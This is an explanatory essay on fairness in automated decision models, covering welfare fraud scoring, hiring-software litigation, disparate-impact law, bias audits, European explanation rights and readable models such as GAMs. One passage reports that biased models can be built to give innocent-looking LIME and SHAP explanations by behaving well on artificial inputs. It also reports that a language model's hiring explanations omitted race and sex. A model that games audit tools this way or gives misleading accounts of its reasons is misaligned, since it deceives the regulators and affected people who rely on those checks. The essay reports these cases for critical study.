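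People on the Smart Check project wanted more time to test and refine the model. But they could not assure the city that the model did not discriminate, and further tests would have exposed more applicants to a possibly unfair investigation. The alderman responsible for social affairs ended the project in November 2023, though the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives Smart Check's end date as September 2023.

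The case shows that passing a bias test on past data is weak assurance that a model will treat new applicants fairly. It doesn't prove that a fair welfare model is impossible, as some readers have concluded, because it was one pilot of one model, which was also bad at finding errors. Caseworkers are left to choose whom to investigate, and they may be biased too, but there is no longer a model that anyone can test.

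Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that Dutch authorities kept nearly all welfare algorithms closed to journalists and researchers, citing privacy and intellectual property. Rotterdam, however, agreed to share the outline of its algorithm and accidentally sent the training data as well, which made it much easier to understand how the algorithm worked.

### Mobley v. Workday

A rejected job applicant usually has even less information about the decision. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. Many large employers use Workday's products to receive and sort applications, and Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through them from 2017 onwards. He alleges that the software blocked him before the employers had considered him, according to Hale (2026) in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening,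 faces California lawsuit over employment tech*. According to the complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

That timing suggests that a program rejected him, but it doesn't show why. A simple rule set by an employer, such as requiring a certain licence, would reject him just as fast at night. The number of rejections doesn't show why either, because he used much the same résumé each time and any weakness in it would affect every application.

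The court has had to decide whether someone can sue a software supplier in such a case. Workday argued that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to its software their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the claims about unequal effects continue.

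In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over can choose to join if Workday's platform has denied them a recommendation since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. At this stage the judge needed to find only that the applicants were similar enough for their claims to proceed together, and she did not find that the software had treated any of them unfairly.

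In the latest reported ruling, in June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These included disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose a Californian company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

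A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. The public still doesn't know whether Workday's software gave older, Black or disabled applicants lower scores, or which employers had switched on which features. If these applicants did do worse, the cause could be Workday's model, the criteria each employer set, or something in the applications. The lawsuit may force Workday to disclose the data that would answer these questions. Sending matched applications through the live product would also help.

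### Liability without intent

Mobley's case depends on disparate impact, the American legal doctrine that an employer can be liable for a practice with unequal effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. The doctrine matters a great deal for decision models because any discrimination they produce is seldom intended.

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination.

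Congress wrote a procedure for disparate-impact cases into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects.

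In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order that told all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review their pending cases. According to the order, the disparate-impact doctrine nearly forces employers to consider race and aim for racial balance. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

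On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In its view, unequal effects should count only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It made three changes to how the government reads the law:

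| Question | What the opinion requires |
|---|---|
| Is the practice justified? | The employer needs to show only that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The opinion presumes that practices are related to the job. |
| Did it cause the disparity? | The worker must show that the specific practice did, starting with the first complaint to the court. |
| Is there an alternative? | The worker must prove that one exists with less unequal effects that works equally well, taking cost into account. |

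The opinion's best argument draws on a case from New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination. According to the opinion, an employer often can't know whether a practice has unequal effects without analysing them by race. Developers of decision models face a similar difficulty, since most methods for making error rates or selection rates more equal require them to look at people's protected attributes, and sometimes to act on them.

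The National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, replies that the law has only ever forbidden practices that are both unequal in effect and unjustified, not disparities alone. It also objects that only Congress and the courts can change the law. The reply seems right about the text. The 1991 amendment requires the employer to show that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that nearly every practice is. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on the principle that, where a statute allows more than one reading, courts should prefer one that avoids a constitutional problem. The courts must decide how far that principle can stretch the 1991 wording.

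The new reading would make a large difference for hiring software. A penalty for the word "women's" might still fail, because it is hard to name a purpose it serves. But commuting distance, the proxy that Evolv dropped, would pass easily, since it predicts who will quit and costs almost nothing to use. The rule on alternatives may matter even more. Obermeyer's team could demonstrate a fairer target because they had the data to train a model on it. A rejected applicant has no such data, and under this reading would have to identify the harmful practice in the first complaint, before the court orders the company to disclose anything.

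The opinion doesn't bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it doesn't amend Title VII or end claims by private citizens or under state law. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that a group of former agency leaders has urged employers to keep checking that their selection criteria relate to the job, because they could still lose a private lawsuit. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, because the Constitution treats distinctions by age less strictly than those by race. The collective action against Workday is about age, so the opinion doesn't cover the largest part of that case.

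It has had more effect on the EEOC, which supported Mobley's argument in court in 2024. The agency is withdrawing its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which tell employers how to show that a test with unequal effects predicts performance. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed removing reporting requirements from the regulations under which large employers submit counts of their staff by race and sex. Without those counts, outsiders would find it harder to notice a disparity.

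### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, so an audit could have missed two of Mobley's three complaints.

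For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one likely violation, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

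Even a published ratio is weak evidence of what caused a disparity. Suppose a tool advances everyone who holds a required licence, and 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have one. The ratio for women is 0.6, although the tool applies the same rule to both sexes. A ratio can also pass the 0.8 test when employers do discriminate. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted applicants with Black names at 0.92 times the rate for White names. Because names were randomly assigned, the gap shows that those employers discriminated on average.

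Combining data from several employers can also hide bias. The city's rules let an employer rely, under some conditions, on an audit that does this. Some of the companies in Kline's experiment favoured men and others favoured women, so a pooled ratio for them would be close to 1. Local Law 144 does not require it, but an auditor with access to the live tool could avoid both problems by testing each employer's settings separately with pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

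## Why fairness is a reason to make decision models intelligible

New York's auditors compare men with women, and ethnic groups with one another, because the city's rules name those groups. Such an audit can find only the problems that somebody thought of in advance, and much of the argument for intelligible models starts from that limit.

### Biases that nobody thought to list

Researchers noticed that word embeddings had picked up an unintended pattern from text, placing "nurse" near "she". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use this example to argue that developers can't specify some goals completely. A developer can train a program to make fewer wrong predictions because it can count the errors, but nobody can list everything that might make a credit score discriminatory. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap "incompleteness" and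 distinguish it from uncertainty. A statistician can calculate how uncertain a bank's estimates are when it has few past loans to learn from, but nobody can calculate the size of a bias that no one has thought to check for.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way developers evaluate models. The usual measures only compare predictions with the right answers. A hiring program should pick productive workers and also be ethical and legal, but training can't directly maximise ethics or legality. Lipton infers that if people still want an explanation after seeing good accuracy figures, they care about something those figures don't measure.

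Testing more groups is of limited help because the number of groups grows very quickly as features are combined. Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 features. If each were a yes-or-no question, the answers to any three of them would define 3,640 groups, such as people who have savings, have claimed before and live alone. Even if the model treated all these groups equally well, a statistical test with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would show a disparity for about 182 of them.

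People who know a field often can't list beforehand the unfair patterns a model might learn, but they may recognise one when they see it. An auditor checking for bias by race or sex would probably not have thought to look for the Dutch insurers' surcharge on flats with a letter in their number. Anyone who read the price formula would have seen the surcharge and could have asked what it was for. So the argument is that someone who knows the field should be able to see what a model relies on, because testing for known biases isn't enough.

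But an intelligible model helps only if readers notice what is unfair in it. Commuting distance seems a sensible way to predict who will quit a job, but where housing is segregated it can act as a proxy for race, and a reader may miss this. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers notice such problems. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) describes mixed results from studies of how explanations affect users.

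Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think a program needs to be intelligible if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well that they trust the results. Their examples include sorting mail by postcode and choosing advertisements. But it is hard to know in advance which programs are harmless, and advertising was a poor example, given the arrest-record advertisements that appeared with African-American-sounding names.

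### One loan, four explanations

At least four groups may want to understand a decision model. Developers want to find and remove bias. Users, such as loan officers, want to know when to overrule the model. The people being judged want to contest decisions, and regulators have to check that the system complies with the law. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division, with a fifth group for organisations that deploy the system.

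An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless to another. Suppose a bank adds up points and lends to anyone who reaches 20. An applicant called Ana gets 12:

| Fact | Ana | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | 1 point per €100 | +24 |
| Existing debt | €4,000 | minus 1 point per €500 | −8 |
| Years with employer | 3 | 2 points per year | +6 |
| Postcode | eastern district | minus 10 points in some districts | −10 |
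| Total | | | 12 |

The bank tells Ana that she would have got the loan without her debts. This is true, since she would have scored exactly 20, and it gives her something to work on. But she would also have got the loan, with 22 points, if she had lived elsewhere. The bank doesn't mention this, and Ana can't contest a deduction she doesn't know about. If a thousand of these letters mentioned only debt, a developer looking for bias could read them all and learn nothing about postcodes.

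The loan officer needs Ana's own figures, which show three years with her employer. The officer may know that she spent the previous six years at a sister company. Counting all nine years would give her 18 points instead of 6 and raise her total to 24, so the officer has a good reason to overrule the model. The general formula would not have revealed this, because it contains nothing about Ana.

The formula is more useful to the developer than any single case because it shows that everyone in certain districts loses 10 points. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise expect explaining the whole model to help more with finding bias, and explaining one decision to help more with justifying it.

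The formula doesn't show who lives in those districts. To decide whether the deduction is lawful, a regulator would also want to know which groups it affects, how often those groups repay and how the bank justifies the deduction.

Pi describes a related conflict over length. An engineer may want an explanation that is faithful to the model, however complicated, while a customer may prefer a short one. Shortening an explanation means leaving something out, and the bank usually chooses what. Ana's bank had an obvious reason to mention her debts and not her postcode.

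### What European data protection law requires

European data protection law mainly serves the person being judged. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score without looking at it. A credit bureau can't always avoid it by leaving the final decision to a bank, because the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2023 that a bureau's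 score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2016 Lipton wrote that it was an open question what form such an explanation would take, and how anyone could tell a correct explanation from one that was merely reassuring. The Court of Justice answered part of this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough, and another court asked what the firm had to do in practice.

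The ruling, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

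The letter about Ana's debts follows the Court's suggestion, but it probably wouldn't satisfy the whole ruling, since she still wouldn't know that the bank had used her postcode. If the bank added that fact, she could ask why her address matters, but she still couldn't tell whether the bank turned away one ethnic group more often than another.

Enforcement can lead to large fines for companies, but it can be slow for the people affected. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned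 events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. Pi cites critics who object that a right to contest decisions puts the burden on individuals, who have to notice the problem and appeal. The drivers' case supports this objection, although a human rights organisation helped them.

The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR to allow automated decisions under certain conditions. The present rule forbids them, with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit. An early draft by the member states dropped this change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their position in October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, before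 the two sides negotiate. The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the GDPR. Since February 2026 it has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, unless they use especially sensitive data.

### The AI Act and American credit notices

The GDPR's restriction doesn't apply when a person makes a real decision with a program's advice. The EU's AI Act covers many of these cases because it regulates "high-risk" systems, which include most programs for hiring people or judging their creditworthiness. Hummel and colleagues set out the Act's main duties. Article 13 requires suppliers to make a system clear enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign that oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and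 to tell people when the system is involved in a decision about them. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by such a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

These duties serve some of the four purposes better than others. Hummel and colleagues worked on a program that predicts how long intensive care patients will need to stay, so that a coordinator can decide whom to move to another ward. They found that the Act covers suppliers and the organisations that use their systems at length, but covers little of what the person reading the prediction needs. A hospital could therefore receive full documentation while its coordinator gets a prediction that is hard to question.

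The high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amendment that received final approval in June 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant in Europe will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

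Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an application to tell the applicant the main reasons. Replying that the score was too low isn't enough. (The Act places this duty on the lender, although Pi assigns it to the credit bureau.) Unlike the GDPR's restriction, the duty applies whether a program or a person made the decision.

The main reasons for a decision depend on what the lender compares the applicant with. Ana's only deductions are for her postcode and her debts, so a notice might list those two. But if the lender compared her with a typical successful applicant who earns €4,000 a month, she would score 16 points lower on income, and income would head the list. Both notices would be accurate, but Ana couldn't tell from either one whether the reasons are fair.

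### The case for testing outcomes

Investigators have found many of the best-known cases of unfairness without reading a model. ProPublica counted errors in the COMPAS scores without needing the formula behind them. Obermeyer's team compared health scores with patients' illnesses. Smart Check is the most awkward case for supporters of intelligible models, because Amsterdam deliberately chose a model that its staff could read, yet still discovered the bias by counting whom the model wrongly flagged. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that research on fairness flourished without intelligible models once researchers had formal definitions to work with.

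Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose add a reason of principle in *On Fairness and Interpretability*. People can judge an explanation from a single decision, but to judge fairness they usually have to look at the process or at many decisions together. For example, Ana's table would be the same whether the eastern districts were home to one ethnic minority or to a cross-section of the city.

This objection shows that reading a model can't prove it fair. Reading is still necessary, because counting outcomes, as New York's auditors do, seldom reveals the cause of a gap. To find the cause, someone has to look at what the model uses, and a developer can't fix the problem without knowing the cause.

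The health program shows that a list of weights may not be enough either. Obermeyer's team could explain the gap because they knew that the program predicted costs. The weights would probably have looked sensible, since they predicted costs well. A reader therefore needs to know a model's target and where its labels came from, as well as its formula.

Testing by group also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. *The Digital Omnibus*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff's account of the Commission's proposals, describes a new Article 4a of the AI Act that would permit using such data to detect and reduce bias. Without this data, a developer can still read a formula and ask why it contains postcodes, but can't measure which groups the postcodes affect.

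### People are opaque too

Asking programs for explanations that people can't provide may seem unfair. Lipton points out that nobody can trace the workings of a human brain, and that we may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. Journalists and social scientists have found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" in hiring and college admissions often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

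Lipton takes this as a warning against after-the-fact explanations for programs, which can be just as plausible and misleading. Pi cites experiments that support this, in which researchers modified biased models so that two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, produced innocent-looking explanations. These tools estimate how much each feature contributed to a result by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. The altered inputs often look artificial, so a developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves well on artificial-looking inputs. Language models' own explanations can mislead too. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations didn't mention race or sex.

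The comparison with people is therefore a better argument against after-the-fact explanations than against directly readable models. A bank can't inspect how a loan officer's brain reaches a decision, but it can often choose a model whose workings it can read. It also has more reason to check a program than to check any one employee, since the program may apply the same mistake to every applicant.

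### Secrets, gaming and the cost of simplicity

Companies often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a reasonable compromise, though it means an applicant may have to wait for the authority or court to decide how much of the explanation they can see.

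Applicants might also use an explanation to game the model. Lipton gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which chose a simple type of model partly because people could interpret it. Its scores depend partly on how much people owe relative to what they could borrow. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit is using 50% of it. If they get the limit raised to $4,000, the figure falls to 25%, although they are no better able to repay. If enough people do this, the score becomes a worse predictor of repayment.

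The risk of gaming depends on the feature and on who receives the explanation. If Ana pays off her debts because of the bank's letter, her score improves for a good reason. She can't easily change her postcode to raise her score, and showing the formula to a regulator doesn't help applicants game it. FICO has suggested ways for people to improve their scores, so it evidently thinks some disclosure is worth the risk. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where fraudsters could learn what to avoid from a full explanation.

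Keeping a model simple can also make it less fair. A 2019 paper by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, cited by Deepak P and colleagues, shows that making a simple model more complex can improve both its accuracy and its fairness. Suppose a bank lends on income alone. Among the people it rejects are 100 from a poorer group who have always paid their rent, and 95 of them would repay a loan. Among those it accepts are 100 from a richer group who have often missed their rent, and only 70 of them would repay. If the bank also considered rent and lent to the first 100 instead of the second, 25 more loans would be repaid and the poorer group would get 100 more loans.

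This is a good argument against crude rules, but a more complex model can still be intelligible. Smart Check, for example, was readable with all its features. Ana's bank could add a line for rent payments to her table, and she could still read it.

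## What people have found by reading decision models

A table of points like the one at Ana's bank is easy to read but crude, because each extra €100 of income earns one point whether the applicant makes €1,000 a month or €10,000. A generalised additive model (GAM) also adds up a separate contribution from each input, but it replaces the fixed rules with curves learned from past cases. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a GAM.

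### One curve for each input

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a GAM on the records of pneumonia patients. The data covered 14,199 people, of whom 10.86% died. The model estimates a patient's risk of death from 46 features:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If x₁ is age, then f₁(x₁) is the height of the age curve at the patient's age. The constant β₀ is the starting score, here about −2.1. The score is in log odds, which convert to a probability through 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so −2.1 means a risk of about 11%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and nothing else unusual, scores at least −2.1 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.75, a risk of at least 32%.

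The last terms cover pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. Among patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. A single age curve can't show both patterns, so the model has an extra term for age and cancer together, which can be shown as a heat map. Training fits the single-feature curves first, then adds pairs that help explain the remaining errors. The final model includes 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model can be shown in 56 pictures.

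Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor who distrusts one can flatten it without raising or lowering the predictions overall.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia records came from a 1990s project to predict which patients could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But the researchers also tried a program that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

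In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because the rule rated them low-risk would have taken away the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, but they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received quick treatment, and the network would now send them home too. They chose logistic regression, a simpler but less accurate model in which each input's effect on the score is a straight line.

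Two decades later, the GAM showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got faster or more intensive care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects in pneumonia records from 1989. The odds of death were over 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. An effect as large as asthma's would cut the feverish 86-year-old's estimated risk from 32% to about 27%. The estimates did not depend on the type of model, so an opaque model trained on the same records would probably make the same mistake without anyone being able to see it.

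The curves also suggested a difference between men and women that few auditors would have thought to test. On a blood test for kidney function, men's risk of death changed abruptly near the round number 40, while women's rose smoothly. Lengerich and colleagues think doctors may have followed the treatment threshold more strictly for men.

However, people reading the curve had to know that asthma is dangerous in order to find the result suspicious, and how hospitals treat asthmatics in order to explain it. The correct figure can't be estimated from the records either, because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care.

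*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how researchers and a physician edited the same pneumonia model on a video call. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatics an average risk, and acknowledged that the true risk might be higher. They also removed an implausible fall in risk after the age of 100. This edit affected only 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, but a disproportionate number were women, because women live longer. The editing tool showed this disparity, so the team could consider whether the change was fair.

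People who edit a model become responsible for the result. Seven data scientists tried a tool for editing models on a lending model and liked it, but one worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. Two of them already had to remove strange patterns from models at work so that the reasons they gave rejected loan applicants would make sense. Removing such patterns could make a model fairer or just make its decisions easier to defend.

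### Keeping race in the model until training is over

In the 2017 talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana described bias by race, gender and social class as the "same story" as asthma, because the problem again lies in the data. He advised keeping the sensitive feature in the model during training and removing its curve afterwards.

The blue and green job applicants from the earlier example show why. Managers had hired 60% of the blue group and 30% of the equally qualified green group, and a model trained without the group penalised southern postcodes, where most green applicants lived. A simple additive model trained on both group and postcode starts everyone at 0.45, adds 0.15 for blue and subtracts 0.15 for green. The postcode contributes nothing because it made no difference to hiring once the group was known. Deleting the group's contribution therefore gives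 everyone a score of 0.45.

It works this well only because the managers were prejudiced against the group itself. If they had also looked down on southern addresses, the postcode would have kept a penalty of its own, and someone would have had to recognise that penalty as unfair too. The developer also needs to know each past applicant's group, as with reweighting.

### Two readable copies of COMPAS

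People can use GAMs to study a model they aren't allowed to inspect. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained two GAMs on data about the same people, one to imitate the opaque model's scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. Because each GAM is a sum of curves, the researchers could subtract one model's curves from the other's to see where the scores departed from the outcomes.

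Researchers tested the method on models they already knew something about. Chicago's police had released 16 features and said that their risk score used eight of them, not including race or sex. The imitation model's curves were flat for the eight unused features. For a simple published formula that predicts whether a person stopped by the police has a weapon, the imitation model recovered the exact weights of 3, 1 and 1.

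On COMPAS, the risk score at the centre of ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe, the two models agreed closely about the number of prior offences but disagreed about race. The imitation assigned black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes supported. It also assigned women too much risk and men too little, which fits Corbett-Davies and Goel's finding that women reoffended less than men with the same score.

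The result for race is weaker than it looks. Every model trained to imitate COMPAS, including the complex ones, had a typical error of at least about 2 points on the 10-point scale, and a statistical test suggested that ProPublica's data was missing important information that COMPAS used. If that information differs between black and white defendants, its effect may appear in the imitation as an effect of race. The data also measures outcomes by rearrests, which may be biased.

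Tan and colleagues also audited loan ratings from Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the American housing crisis, than it did later. This pattern was much weaker in the company's ratings than in the actual defaults, a discrepancy that an audit for bias by race or sex would have missed. One possible reason is that the company was slow to update its model.

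The original model can be racially biased through other features even when the imitation's curve for race is flat, although the paper suggests that a flat curve would indicate no racial bias of any kind. Suppose someone builds an imitation of the postcode model above, using both postcode and group. Postcode explains the original model's scores perfectly, so the curve for group is flat, yet the original model still accepts far more blue applicants than green ones.

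### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use intelligible models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation can't match the model perfectly, because then it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the reader doesn't know which people those are.

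An explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race. A second model could imitate its output fairly well with the rule "high risk because black", although the original never used race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own formula to the COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's counts of wrongly flagged defendants.

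Rudin also has practical objections to COMPAS. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if each has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. The score also doesn't include how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take that into account separately, but a judge who can't see the formula may not realise the score leaves it out. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

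Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data organised into meaningful features such as age or income. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions much more.

The hospital results support this. Caruana and colleagues tested models on predicting deaths from pneumonia and returns to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the probability that each model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random one who didn't.

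| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM, single curves | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Readable models do less well on other data. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets, using a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On one, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, a popular opaque method, scored 0.815. On another, they scored 0.476 and 0.942, while a single decision tree scored 0.844 and the paper's own readable method scored 0.878. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs compete well on data in tables, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination. For photographs and recorded speech, Caruana recommends neural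 networks instead.

It is also hard to know in advance which readable method to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into categories, as many decisions about people do.

Rudin is probably right about most decisions that rely on a few dozen recorded facts, but a developer should test this each time. It also matters how readable the accurate model is. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the pairwise terms in GAMs are often so jagged that practitioners can't interpret them or compare them with what they know. Restricting each pair to one simple, smooth shape gave about the same accuracy on six datasets as a GAM with single curves, and close to that of a GAM with ordinary pairs.

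### What a simple rule can cost

The bank that ignored rent payments showed how a simpler model can be less fair. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves a general version of this. It defines simplifying as choosing a few features and giving everyone who matches on them the same average score. The proof assumes that group membership has no bearing on how qualified someone is once all the other features are known, and that the better a set of features is, the rarer it is in the disadvantaged group compared with the advantaged one.

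Suppose a college ignores admission essays. Among the applicants with good grades, 100 come from richer schools and 100 from poorer schools. Strong essays were written by 80 of the applicants from richer schools and 40 of those from poorer schools. Whatever their school, 90% of those who wrote strong essays and 50% of the others would graduate.

Without the essays, all 200 applicants get the same score, a 74% chance of graduating. But a college that also looks at the type of school would estimate 82% for the richer schools and 66% for the poorer ones. This gives it a reason to prefer applicants from richer schools, which it would not have if it had read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simplification that ignores group membership creates this incentive. They suggest that laws that stopped American employers from asking about criminal records may be a real example. In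 a field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, perhaps because employers began to guess from race.

Their other theorem says that, for every simple rule, a more complex rule exists that admits better-qualified people and more of the disadvantaged group. With 40 places to fill, and a lottery whenever applicants are tied, the college could do any of these:

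| Rule | Admitted from poorer schools | Share who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades | 20 | 74% |
| Good grades and a strong essay | about 13 | 90% |
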